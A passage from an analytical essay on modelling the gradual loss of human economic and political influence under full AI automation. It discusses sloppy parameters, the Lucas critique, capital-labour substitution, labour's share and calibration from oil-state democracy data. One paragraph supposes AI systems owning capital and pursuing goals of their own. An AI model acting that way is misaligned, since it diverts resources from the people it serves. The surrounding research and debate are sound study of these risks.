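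A good fit is also weak evidence that the model has the right mechanism. *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026) points out that if behaviour barely depends on most parameters, reproducing the behaviour tells us almost nothing about their values or whether the processes they describe are at work.

### A simulated economy

Naumann-Woleske, Knicker and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Models*, applied these tools to Mark-0, a simulated economy of many individual firms and one combined household sector, without fitting it to real data. They varied 14 parameters around standard values, including the interest rate, the speed of hiring and firing, and the debt level at which firms go bankrupt, and measured how much the simulated output changed.

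One or two directions dominated, and the other eigenvalues were around 100,000 times smaller than the largest. Estimating the sloppiest direction as precisely as the stiffest would take about 100,000 times as much data, which Naumann-Woleske and colleagues call infeasible in macroeconomics. The standard models economists use for monetary policy were sloppy too. Their behaviour depended mostly on the parameters for outside shocks, and the deeper economic parameters typically had little influence.

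The stiff directions in Mark-0 pointed towards the nearest tipping point. Starting from full employment, one step in the stiffest direction produced lasting unemployment, while an equal step in the sloppiest direction changed almost nothing. Naumann-Woleske and colleagues used this finding to build a search method that moves along stiff directions to find a model's other possible behaviours. With two parameters free, it found all four of the model's known regimes from a good starting point. With all 14 free, it was less reliable, and from one starting point it never left the initial regime.

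This is mildly encouraging for estimating couplings. In the symmetric model, too, the combination that can be estimated from the data is the net repair, which reaches zero exactly at the critical point. It might therefore be possible to estimate how close a society is to the threshold without knowing which coupling is responsible. However, each Mark-0 run lasted 30,000 time steps, while a century of monthly statistics has only 1,200.

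### Does sloppiness depend on the choice of parameters?

The eigenvalues depend on how a modeller writes the parameters. Transtrum and colleagues concede that expressing a rate in kilohertz instead of hertz changes the eigenvalues without altering any prediction, and that a suitable transformation can produce any set of positive eigenvalues. In *The geometry of sloppiness*, Dufresne, Harrington and Raman (2016) trace this to a hidden assumption in the usual measure, which applies ordinary distance to the parameters as if a step of a given length meant the same in every direction.

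Gutenkunst and colleagues use logarithms, which compare relative changes and so remove the effect of units. They also argue that their choice of parameters is not arbitrary, because experiments and evolution act on reaction rates. Transtrum and colleagues examine the range of predictions a model can produce, which stays the same however one labels the parameters. In sloppy models these ranges also shrink steadily from one direction to the next. *Causal Geometry* (2020) proposes measuring sloppiness against the interventions people could carry out. That suits policy questions best, since governments can act on lobbying or media ownership but not on the abstract combination of parameters that an eigenvector represents.

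None of this helps distinguish the two societies, because an eigenvalue of exactly zero stays zero however one rewrites the parameters. If a modeller rewrote the equation in terms of net repair and g, the record would determine the net repair but would not constrain g at all.

A sloppy model can still have parameters that are all well determined. In *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014) simulated a chemical pathway with 16 parameters and chose extra experiments to supplement the original data. The model remained sloppy, but the average uncertainty in the parameters fell to 4.7% and the largest to 10.5%. This is possible because sloppiness depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues, and even the smallest can be large enough for the parameters to be well determined.

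### Data that would break the tie

Keeping separate records for the economy, the state and culture would be a first step toward identifying the couplings. In the same pathway, Chis and colleagues compared ways of using 56 measurements. The eigenvalues spanned about 20 orders of magnitude when they measured only the first and last of the 14 substances, but about 6 when they spread the measurements over all 14.

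But separate records add little if the three losses always rise together. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) proves that a single run of a linear system reveals only how the system behaves in the directions the run covers. If the three losses are always equal, the run covers only one direction. Small differences between the domains would in principle make rival explanations distinguishable, but *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) shows that the closer a system starts to such a restricted path, the longer those explanations remain indistinguishable.

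A shock to a single domain would help much more. Suppose an event removes some of people's economic influence and leaves the state and culture untouched at first. Subtracting the equation for the state from the one for the economy gives

d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = −r(1 + g)(x₁ − x₂)

The gap between the two losses closes at 0.145 per year in the fast-repair society, halving in about 5 years, and at 0.025 per year in the slow-repair one, halving in about 28. Researchers could calculate the coupling by subtracting the net repair of 0.01 from the closing rate and dividing by three, which gives 0.045 per year for the fast-repair society and 0.005 for the slow-repair one.

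The available data could identify the couplings only if they were collected at the right time. *Why the Swing Parameters Are Sloppy* (2026), which analyses a model of electricity generators, finds that data from long after a disturbance leave two parameters undetermined, and that a larger disturbance does not help. When the measurements start during the initial response, one of the two becomes the best-determined parameter in the model. Similarly, a survey of political influence every ten years would miss most of what happens in the fast-repair society.

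Deliberate interventions would also help distinguish between the explanations. If people had already lost 30% of their influence and the government halved every coupling, the loss would begin to fall by about 1.2 percentage points a year in the fast-repair society, but would keep rising by 0.05 points a year in the slow-repair society.

Interventions can also expose faults in the model. *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) re-examined the growth-factor model with 48 parameters. Other researchers had selected five experiments that should have determined every parameter to within 10%. The paper simulated those experiments with a more detailed model of 70 parameters in place of reality, and fitted the simpler model to the results. The misfit should have been about 7,000 but was never below 96,000.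 The parameter estimates were much tighter than before, but the model had lost its predictive power because the new experiments depended on details that it left out. A reform that weakened one coupling could likewise provoke responses that three equations don't contain, such as companies finding new ways to influence the state.

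## Would couplings measured today survive full automation?

Any coupling measured today, however precisely, is measured in a society whose employers, armies and tax offices still need people. If the couplings depend on that need, full automation would change them. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who raised it about the statistical models that governments used to plan economic policy.

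### Lucas's argument

Such a model has the form

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, ε_t)

where y is the state of the economy, x is policy, ε is a random shock and θ stands for the parameters, which economists estimate from past data. To predict the effect of a new policy, they change x and keep θ. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), objected that θ sums up the decisions of households and firms, who decide partly on the basis of what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes their expectations, and therefore θ.

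One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Some economists had concluded that a government could buy permanently higher employment with permanently higher inflation. In Lucas's version, each producer sees the price of their own good but not the general price level. A higher price may mean that customers want more of the good, in which case it pays to produce more, or only that all prices are rising. Producers guess from experience, and output exceeds its trend by

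hβ × (actual price level − expected price level)

where β is how willing producers are to shift work from one period to another, and h is the share of unexpected price variation that comes from individual goods rather than from general inflation.

An economist will find a stable relation between inflation and output while average inflation and its volatility stay roughly constant. But a government that raises inflation permanently gains nothing from it, because producers come to expect the higher rate. If the policy also makes prices more erratic, the slope hβ falls. In an invented example, β is 0.8 and h is 0.5, so the slope is 0.4. If the variance of the general price level rises ninefold, h falls to 0.1 and the slope to 0.08, although β is unchanged.

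The resulting errors can be large. Economists had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit by assuming that firms thought it permanent. Lucas calculated that the effect could be roughly 4.5 times the estimate if firms expected the credit to last about a year and return after about five, because they would hurry to invest while it lasted.

Lucas's remedy was to estimate how θ depends on policy by modelling the decisions behind it. Economists came to call the quantities that should stay fixed, chiefly people's preferences and the available technology, "deep" parameters. In the inflation example, β is deep and h is not. Lucas added that economists can predict people's responses to a new policy only if people understand it as a rule. If policy changes without an announced pattern, the responses will be unsystematic. A transition to full automation would probably resemble this second case,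 since nobody could tell people in advance what rules the new economy would follow.

### A coupling that contains the state's need for taxes

The coupling from economy to state could have the same structure as Lucas's slope. In another invented example, researchers find that government responsiveness falls by 0.4 points for every point of economic weight that citizens lose. The reason is that officials listen to the people who fund them, so that

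slope = 0.8 × w

where w is the share of state revenue that comes from taxed wages, currently 50%. Machines then replace most workers, the state taxes AI companies instead, and w falls to 5%. The slope falls to 0.04, a tenth of its old value, even though officials treat their funders exactly as they did before.

If the coupling from economy to state weakens because the government no longer needs its citizens' money, the government may become less responsive to them. If responsiveness comes only from this need, it equals the slope times citizens' economic weight, so a 90% cut in the slope reduces responsiveness by 90% even if their economic weight hasn't changed. In the three-domain model, however, the weaker coupling looks like an improvement. If every relative coupling is 0.4, cutting this one to 0.04 lowers the loop gain from 0.8 to about 0.66. The linear model misses the loss of responsiveness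 unless the modeller adds it by hand, as a direct push on the state.

### How much the critique has mattered in practice

Most economists accepted Lucas's logic but had trouble finding the effect in data. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), Ericsson and Irons collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), a statistical review of the literature, reports that empirical support for the critique disappears once one discounts models with questionable specifications.

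Ericsson and Irons illustrated their case by testing the demand for money in the United Kingdom for "super-exogeneity". In this test, the researcher first establishes that policy changed at some date, then checks whether the equation for people's behaviour changed too. If it didn't, the critique does not apply to that equation and that policy change.

Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, also tested Lucas's remedy, which was to use models that assume households and firms plan ahead. They compared two of these forward-looking models with a backward-looking model of the kind Lucas had attacked, which predicted inflation and output from past values. Their American data covered 1966 to 1997, a period in which the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, changed its approach to inflation, most sharply in October 1979. Splitting the data at 1979 revealed a significant break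 in both forward-looking models (p = 0.0015 or less) but not in the backward-looking one (p = 0.35). The forward-looking models also fitted the data much worse. However, a search over all possible dates found a break in the backward-looking model in 1983 (p = 0.019).

These results suggest that a relation can survive a real change in policy, but the tests may have been too weak to find the breaks. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy in which the Lucas critique was quantitatively important and found that the super-exogeneity test could not detect it in small samples. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, simulated an economy 20,000 times, each time for 143 quarters, with a central bank that began to fight inflation much harder partway through. The standard test for a break found one in the output equation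 3% of the time and in the inflation equation 9% of the time. Both rates are close to the 5% false alarm rate they had set for the test.

The tests failed because the new policy had also changed the size of the random errors, which the standard method assumes to be constant. Correcting for this raised the detection rates to 17% for output and 45% for inflation. Doubling the data raised the rate for inflation to 78% but did not improve the rate for output. When Lubik and Surico applied a corrected test to actual American data, they found breaks in both equations in the early 1980s, where the standard test had found none.

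The older findings of stability are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, and weaker still as evidence about couplings. Researchers have far fewer than 143 usable measurements of political influence. If automation has so far reduced w from 50% to 48%, the slope in the tax example has moved from 0.4 to 0.384, which is too small a change for any survey to detect. The policy change was also small compared with full automation, since a central bank altered how it set interest rates in an economy where people still did the work. Estrella and Fuhrer themselves warn that stability across past changes doesn't guarantee stability across future ones.

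### Do the deep parameters hold?

Lucas's remedy relies on deep parameters staying constant, and economists already have reason to doubt that they do. Hurtado notes in *DSGE models and the Lucas critique* that supposedly deep parameters also shift after policy changes, because the models that contain them leave things out or get them wrong. Technology is also hard to treat as constant when the change under study is a new technology. Lucas conceded in a footnote that production drifts as technology changes.

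In February 2026, Kulveit, lead author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, went further, arguing that most economic models of a world with human-level AI are irrelevant or misleading because they rely on assumptions so basic that economists rarely state them. One is that people's preferences are fairly stable and their own. Kulveit compares people living alongside much more capable AI to a five-year-old whose parents can change what she wants, often just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. Another is that property rights are secure. Ownership is often an entry in a database, and it depends on a state willing and able to enforce it. A third is that all consumption ultimately serves people. If AI systems own capital and have goals of their own, some spending will serve those goals instead.

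He also roughly calculates that if a forecast depends on ten such assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 0.6%. This treats the assumptions as independent and supposes that one wrong assumption ruins the forecast, so it is better read as a warning than as an estimate.

One reader sympathised but asked which conclusions fail. Models that predict explosive growth, or a shrinking share of income for workers, don't seem to depend on whether AI systems consume things or influence human tastes. Kulveit answered that he had not wanted to critique individual works, then named two: a 2024 model by Acemoglu, and an essay on capital and labour by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel. He put the chance that their central assumptions hold at roughly one in a thousand and one in a hundred, respectively. He did not show in that reply where any specific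 conclusion fails.

His essay contains one such case. Economists often argue that people will keep their jobs because of comparative advantage, since even an AI that is better at everything should specialise and leave the rest to people. This argument assumes that the AI's time is scarce. If a company can simply start another copy, a person can earn no more than the copy costs to run, which Kulveit suggests could be one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage. The theorem still holds, but it no longer implies that anyone can live on their wages.

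The reader has a point about growth, but Kulveit's objection is more damaging for couplings, because some of the assumptions he lists are themselves couplings. A model that takes property rights as given sets one of the state's effects on the economy to zero. The sceptical argument that people will keep their influence because they own the machines holds only if that effect is weak or the state continues to support them. Likewise, a model with fixed preferences leaves out any effect of AI-made culture on what people buy and vote for.

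### When a constant is good enough

No model can explain all of its parameters, so some have to stay fixed. Growth models usually hold the savings rate and population growth constant, although both depend on culture and politics. *On the System-Theoretical Foundations of Non-Economic Parameter Constancy Assumptions in Economic Growth* (Stijepic, 2017) works out when this is reasonable. In the general problem, society determines the economy's parameters and the economy changes society, much as in the three-domain model.

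Past constancy is poor evidence of future constancy. A political system may stay the same while the economy remains within a certain range, then start to change once the economy leaves that range. Data from inside the range would contain no sign of this. Slow changes can also accumulate over decades, or across several institutions that each change too little to matter. Stijepic concludes that measurements can't rule out such thresholds without a theory of how the non-economic system works.

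A parameter can reasonably be treated as constant if it settles down while the economy keeps changing. Stijepic calls this situation a partial dynamic equilibrium. In a worked example, social change lowers population growth towards a floor. The effect is visible early on, but a standard model with a constant rate works well once population growth is close to the floor. In the tax example, the coupling would become constant again if w settled at 5%. Its value would then be 0.04, so the 0.4 measured today would no longer apply. A model with a fixed coupling would also miss the transition from 0.4 to 0.04.

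### Letting the coupling change

A modeller can follow Lucas and replace the coupling with the mechanism behind it. This requires knowing the mechanism, but a single measurement is consistent with many. The three invented mechanisms below all give a slope of 0.4 today.

| What officials respond to | Slope | w = 50% | w = 45% | w = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funders, in proportion to their share | 0.8w | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
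| Funders, mainly when their share is large | 1.6w² | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.004 |
| Mostly laws and habits | 0.3 + 0.2w | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

At a wage share of 5%, the highest slope is almost eighty times the lowest. Researchers could narrow this range by comparing places where w already differs. Lucas did this for inflation. His model implies a flatter slope where demand is more volatile, and he tested this on data from several countries. For taxation, states funded mainly by oil revenue come closest to the low end of the range. Such comparisons would test the mechanism only under human government and human labour, so the 0.8 could still change if, for example, AI made protests easier to suppress.

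The next step is to let the coupling change during a simulation, depending on the model's current values. Suppose w falls in proportion to citizens' economic weight. If that weight halves, w drops to 25% and the slope in the first row of the table falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Responsiveness, which is the slope times economic weight, then falls by 75%, whereas a fixed slope would predict a fall of only 50%. The feedback curve that bends as losses grow also describes a changing coupling, but its strength depends on the size of the loss rather than on where the state gets its money.

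Tests for breaks can detect a change in a coupling only after it has happened, and Lubik and Surico's simulations suggest that they often miss it even then. It would be easier to watch the quantities on which the coupling depends. Most governments publish their tax receipts every year, so the accounts would show a fall in w from 50% to 40% long before surveys of political influence could confirm that the slope had dropped from 0.4 to 0.32.

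## How easily can AI replace labour, and how much depends on the answer?

How far a state's revenue shifts from wages to machines depends on how readily firms replace workers when machines get cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 5% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. If they use 20% more, it is 2. Economists have studied this number longer than any other in the argument for gradual disempowerment, and its critical value of 1 comes from theory.

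### From the elasticity to labour's share

The standard model is the constant-elasticity production function

Y = [aK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is output, L is labour, K is effective capital (machines, counted by how much they can do), a is the weight on capital and σ is the elasticity. In a competitive market, each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output. That is a(Y/K)^(1/σ) for capital and (1 − a)(Y/L)^(1/σ) for labour. Multiplying each by its quantity and dividing one by the other gives

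capital's share / labour's share = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so labour's share rises as machines accumulate. In this case, extra machines add little without more workers to use them, and economists call capital and labour gross complements. If σ is above 1, they are gross substitutes and labour's share falls as machines accumulate.

Suppose workers receive 60% of income, so the ratio of capital's share to labour's is 0.67, and effective capital per worker then rises a hundredfold. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.9, the ratio falls by a factor of 100^(1/9), or 1.67, to 0.40. Labour's share rises to 1/1.40, or 71%.

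| Elasticity | Labour's share | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 1.7 times as high | 2.7 times as high |
| 0.9 | 71% | 4.8 times | 5.7 times |
| 1.1 | 50% | 8.0 times | 6.6 times |
| 1.5 | 24% | 14.8 times | 6.0 times |

Wages end up about six times as high in each of the last three rows, but workers' influence differs greatly between them if it depends on people's relative weight in the economy. Measured by labour's share, workers gain economic influence at 0.9 and lose more than half of it at 1.5.

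### What the estimates measure

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below 1. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) cites a review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which finds robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour. Comparisons between countries also support this. Among countries at the technological frontier, capital tends to receive a smaller share of income in those with more capital per worker.

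Publication bias can make the average of published estimates too high. The elasticity cannot be negative in this model, so a researcher who gets a negative estimate may discard it, while an estimate that is too high by the same amount looks acceptable. Correcting for this bias should lower the average, which would strengthen the case that capital and labour are complements. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites surveys with typical medians around 0.5 and two recent studies that found 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.5.

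The best-known dissenter is the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that capital has replaced labour easily for centuries. He pointed out that when Britain and France had unusually little capital in the mid-20th century, capital's share of income dipped. If capital and labour were complements, the shortage of capital would have raised its share. Trammell and Patel answer that both countries regulated capital heavily at the time, and that the pattern may disappear if housing is left out. They also argue that if labour had not been a bottleneck, each new technology could have permanently raised the rate of growth, which has been roughly steady.

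Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, estimate an elasticity for AI itself, which none of the studies above does. In their model, skilled workers combine with equipment, that bundle combines with AI capital, and the result combines with workers without a college degree. They chose the parameters to match American data for 1963 to 2024 on wages, output and the returns to different kinds of capital. The estimated elasticity between AI capital and the bundle of skilled labour and equipment is about 0.89 (interval 0.76 to 0.95). This makes the two complements, so cheaper AI raises the wages of skilled workers relative to others.

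This number isn't comparable with the row for 0.9 above, because it describes AI's relation to a mixture of people and machines, not to labour. It also doesn't measure whether AI replaces less skilled workers, because the model assumes no direct link between them. For most of the period there was no AI capital to measure, so Luduvice and Pinheiro use computers and peripherals instead, a category that includes ordinary office machines and leaves out software. Conditions specific to AI enter only from 2013.

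The interval is also less informative than it looks. The calculation becomes unstable near an elasticity of 1, so Luduvice and Pinheiro excluded values between about 0.95 and 1.05, and the upper end of their interval is the edge of that excluded range. When they repeated the estimation on 500 resampled datasets, every result was below 1, but every search had also started below 1. A separate check that covered values on both sides of 1 found that elasticities above 1, which imply substitutes, fitted the data substantially worse.

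At present, little depends on the exact elasticity, because AI has a weight of only about 2.4% in the skilled part of the model economy. Halving the price of AI eventually raises output by 1.0% if the elasticity is 0.89 and by 0.4% if it is 1.49. The elasticity begins to matter once AI is a large part of the economy, but estimates from today's data are least reliable then.

### One dataset, two answers

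It is uncertain whether research labour and computing power are substitutes or complements inside AI companies. Whitfill and Wu fitted two production functions to data from four AI developers. In the baseline, the two inputs are strong substitutes, but in the alternative the elasticity of substitution is about zero, which means that extra researchers, human or artificial, are useless without extra computing power.

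The alternative assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the leading AI models. If a company's computing power and its models both grow tenfold, it can then run no more experiments than before, whereas it could run ten times as many if it could learn from small ones. The accounts of four companies don't show which kind of experiment drives progress, and the measures of research computing and wages are rough. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity directly.

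Besides computing power for experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers other possible constraints, including human labour, data, and the computing power needed to train and run models. Whether a shortage of one would hold back the rest depends on how strongly they complement one another, so a single elasticity between "AI" and "labour" combines several unknowns.

### When machines learn the last task

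An elasticity measured while people still do some of the work may not hold once machines can do all of it. An invented economy with 100 workers produces only deliveries, each of which needs one unit of driving and one of loading. A worker can do one unit of either task a day, while a machine can do one unit of driving but can't load. With 100 machines, the economy makes 100 deliveries a day. With 10,000 machines it still makes 100, because all the workers are already loading. An extra machine adds nothing, so workers receive all the income. An economist studying this economy would correctly report an elasticity of zero.

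Engineers then build machines that can load. The 10,100 workers and machines now make 5,050 deliveries a day, and a worker adds exactly as much output as a machine. Labour's share falls from 100% to 1%, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour becomes infinite. Driving and loading complement each other as strictly as before, so the change comes entirely from machines being able to do both tasks.

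Jones and Tonetti build this distinction into a model of the American economy. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. They point out that the elasticity between capital and labour equals 0.5 only while the set of automated tasks stays fixed, and is higher when firms can automate more tasks. Historical estimates may capture some of that switching, but no economy has ever automated all of its tasks.

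They call the slowest tasks "weak links", because these limit output however good the others become. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share c of all costs, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is now the elasticity between tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of the economy, so infinitely productive software would make the United States only about 2% richer at σ = 0.5. For all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, the gain is 14% at σ = 0.25, 50% at 0.5 and 238% at 0.75.

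They also simulate the future, with machines gradually taking over tasks in production and research. In the January 2026 version, growth speeds up slowly. Output per person is 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. A one-off 25% increase in research productivity raises the 2040 figure from 4% to 22%.

These figures are provisional. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each year, and they describe this step as the weakest part of their analysis. In January they estimated that machines' productivity had grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people's. By March they had lowered this to at least 3 points.

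The speed of the acceleration depends heavily on σ. In a simplified calculation with their parameters, growth becomes infinite after 178 years. Raising σ from 0.5 to 0.6, with everything else fixed, cuts this to about 73 years, and raising it to 0.7 cuts it to about 28. As σ approaches 0.82, the time approaches zero. Changing σ would also require refitting the other parameters to the historical data, so the real effect could be smaller. Still, the published estimates of 0.4 to 0.7 cover much of this range.

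Labour's long-run share of income depends on whether machines can eventually do every task, and historical data don't constrain the answer. The share falls to zero if they can, but eventually rises to 100% if 3% of tasks can never be automated, because people then hold the only scarce input. In the simulations, output per person is almost the same in both cases for 75 years.

Some critics think the simulations assume the wrong pace of automation. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30%, believing that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. Jones argues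 in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Both sides can therefore accept the same elasticity of substitution between tasks and still disagree about how soon machines will do the remaining tasks.

### Does labour's share fall to zero?

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies what happens after machines can do every task. He assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit, and calls a task a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. If only people did such a task, output elsewhere would outgrow it and its price would climb until it paid to use computers. Firms therefore end up automating every bottleneck. From then on, a worker is worth the computing power that he or she saves, and if all tasks are bottlenecks, output is

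Y = A × (computing power of machines + computing power needed to replace all workers)

where A is the output from one unit of computing. The two terms add up, so people and machines are perfect substitutes, whatever the elasticity was before. The past estimates of 0.5 then have no bearing on the end state.

Labour's share cannot exceed people's share of the total in brackets. Suppose that replacing a worker takes 10¹⁸ operations per second, the top of the range Restrepo quotes for the human brain. Replacing ten billion workers then takes 10²⁸ operations per second, and once machines perform 10³⁰, labour's share is about 1%.

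AI does not have to push overall wages below their previous level. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so employers would have to pay them at least that much. In the delivery economy, each worker ends up earning half a delivery a day, which is what each of 100 workers would produce without machines. Wages could fall below that level if land or energy is scarce, because people in the zone would have to outbid the owners of machines for it. Some human work, such as hospitality or live performance, may survive, but its pay stays below the cost of having a computer do it.

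Trammell and Patel likewise expect capital's share to approach 100% under full automation. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that even if machines can easily replace people, labour's share reaches zero only if the two are perfectly interchangeable, which he says makes labour worthless, or if capital grows for ever. But perfect interchangeability need not make labour worthless. In Restrepo's model, people and machines are perfectly interchangeable, yet workers keep a positive wage, and their share vanishes only because computing power keeps growing. Whether labour's share falls to zero therefore depends on whether capital keeps accumulating.

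Investors keep adding machines only while the return covers depreciation plus a reward for waiting. Albrecht argues that rapid progress raises the return they need, because last year's AI hardware loses value when a better model appears. If depreciation is 30% a year and the reward is 3%, investors will keep adding machines only if the return stays above 33%, however many machines there are. If the return drops below that, accumulation stops, and capital's share of income might settle at 70% or 80%.

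In the constant-elasticity function, labour's share depends heavily on the hurdle h. With an elasticity σ above 1, the return on capital falls as machines accumulate, but never below a floor m. If the hurdle is higher than the floor, capital's share settles at (m/h)^(σ−1). With σ = 1.5, a floor of 20% and a hurdle of 33%, capital's share is 78% and labour's is 22%. If machines lost only 10% of their value each year, the hurdle would be 13%, below the floor, and labour's share would shrink towards zero with the same elasticity.

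The day after Albrecht's reply appeared, Trammell and Patel added a note defining full automation as a state in which machines can do everything and capital is abundant. This definition assumes the abundance that Albrecht doubts. A definition that includes only the first condition, like the one used for the couplings, needs a separate argument that capital would be abundant.

In *GATE* (2025), a simulation by the research group Epoch AI, spending on AI buys computing power, which automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more AI. Users can set how strongly AI and human work complement each other, how much computing power full automation requires, and whether a fixed resource such as land limits growth. Displaced workers either all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the workforce.

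Epoch AI acknowledges several limits of its model that matter most near full automation. The list of tasks is fixed, so no new human work can appear, and the model allows only limited variation in how tasks, capital and fixed resources substitute for one another. It also assumes a benevolent planner who maximises the consumption of one representative household. With only one household, the model can forecast output but can't show some people losing influence to others.

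### From wages to influence

The elasticity affects human influence through pay and through how much damage people can do by refusing to work. In the constant-elasticity model with today's shares, output falls by about a third if half of all workers stop, at any elasticity between 0.9 and 1.5. After a hundredfold rise in effective capital, the same strike cuts output by 39% at an elasticity of 0.9 and by 14% at 1.5. If machines and people are perfect substitutes, it cuts output by less than 1%. Restrepo concludes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that nobody would miss us in a fully automated world.

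People who own machines would still have an income, but Trammell and Patel note that ownership of capital is far more concentrated than income as a whole. In the United States, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital did equally well, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. It would probably become even more unequal, because about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in housing, which would gain little from automation.

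Redistribution could offset some of this loss, but full automation may also make redistribution harder. Owners can move capital by building their next machines in another country. Trammell and Patel calculate that if a country raises its tax on capital, an investor who earns 5% a year would need about a decade to have twice as much capital abroad as at home. With a 100% return, it would take less than a year. In the three-domain model, the economy's restoring rate would then fall at the same time as the direct push rose. Albrecht adds that even a worldwide tax would discourage saving, leading to fewer machines and lower wages for as long as labour still matters.

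Political power might also survive the loss of economic power. Trammell and Patel suggest that people can have political power because they are needed for production or because they are able to destroy, and that technology may give many people the means to destroy even when few are needed for work. In a comment under their essay, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that engineered viruses threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. The commenter added that if the threat did work, governments would have a reason to treat large, free populations as a danger.

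In the same comment, the co-author points out that states depend on people as officials, police and soldiers as well as taxpayers, and expects all these forms of dependence to weaken at roughly the same time as labour's share. If so, labour's share and political influence would fall together even if neither affected the other, because AI would be replacing clerks and soldiers while it replaced other workers. In the three-domain model, replacing clerks and soldiers is a direct push on the state. A researcher who attributed the whole political loss to the economic one would overestimate the coupling, even if they knew the elasticity accurately.

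## Can historical episodes supply the missing numbers?

To separate a coupling from a shared cause, researchers need cases in which people's economic importance changed for reasons that had little to do with politics. History offers a few. Prospectors strike oil and a government can suddenly live without its taxpayers, or foreign competition closes the factories in one town and spares the next. Analogue-based calibration uses the measured effects of such episodes to choose parameter values for a situation nobody has seen. It has five steps:

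1. Pick one link, such as the effect of economic losses on political influence.
2. Find an episode in which something from outside moved the cause.
3. Take the size of the effect from a study of that episode.
4. Convert it into the model's units and time scale.
5. Widen the range to allow for the differences between the episode and full automation.

### From oil exports to a coupling

Oil is a natural starting point because oil fields bring in a lot of money and employ few people. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997 to predict each state's democracy score, on a scale of 0 to 10. The predictors were its score five years earlier, its oil exports as a percentage of GDP, its income and several other factors. Each extra percentage point of oil exports lowered the predicted score by 0.0346 points. For states like Nigeria and Kuwait, where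 oil exports were about 45% of GDP, that amounts to about 1.5 points.

That is the effect after five years. In the three-domain model, the relative coupling g is the lasting political loss per unit of lasting economic loss, so the calculation needs the long-run effect. In Ross's equation 25.3% of a change in the score carries over into the next five years, and the effects add up to

0.0346 / (1 − 0.253) = 0.0463 points per percentage point of oil exports

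Turning this into a coupling requires assuming that each percentage point of GDP from oil exports takes away 1% of people's economic influence, and that each point on the democracy scale is worth 10% of their political influence. People in an economy that consisted entirely of oil exports would then lose 46% of their political influence, which makes g about 0.46. This also assumes that the relationship stays linear well beyond the evidence, since oil exports were below 48% of GDP even in Brunei, the most reliant state Ross lists.

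The carry-over also gives a time scale. If a quarter of a difference remains after five years, the restoring rate is about 0.27 per year, and the coupling strength is 0.46 × 0.27, or roughly 0.13 per year.

Sampling error in the oil coefficient alone gives a range for g from 0.33 to 0.60. g varies more across Ross's other versions of the equation. When he controls for other ways the Arabian Peninsula and sub-Saharan Africa differ from the rest of the world, g falls to 0.18. When he uses one-year instead of five-year lags, g rises to 0.74, although the coupling strength falls to about 0.08 per year because repair is slower too.

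Suppose the other five relative couplings are all 0.4 and the direct push alone would cause a lasting loss of 5% in each domain. The lasting political loss is then 16% if g is 0.18 and 60% if g is 0.74.

### Does oil have this effect at all?

Ross mainly compares countries with one another, and oil states may differ from the rest in ways that no control variable captures. Country fixed effects deal with this by comparing each country with itself over time. When Ross added them, the oil effect was no longer statistically significant.

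Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, based their study on such comparisons, using data going back to 1800. They found no sign that oil holds democracy back, and in their main equation higher oil income went with slightly more democracy. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries individually and found the expected pattern in only eight.

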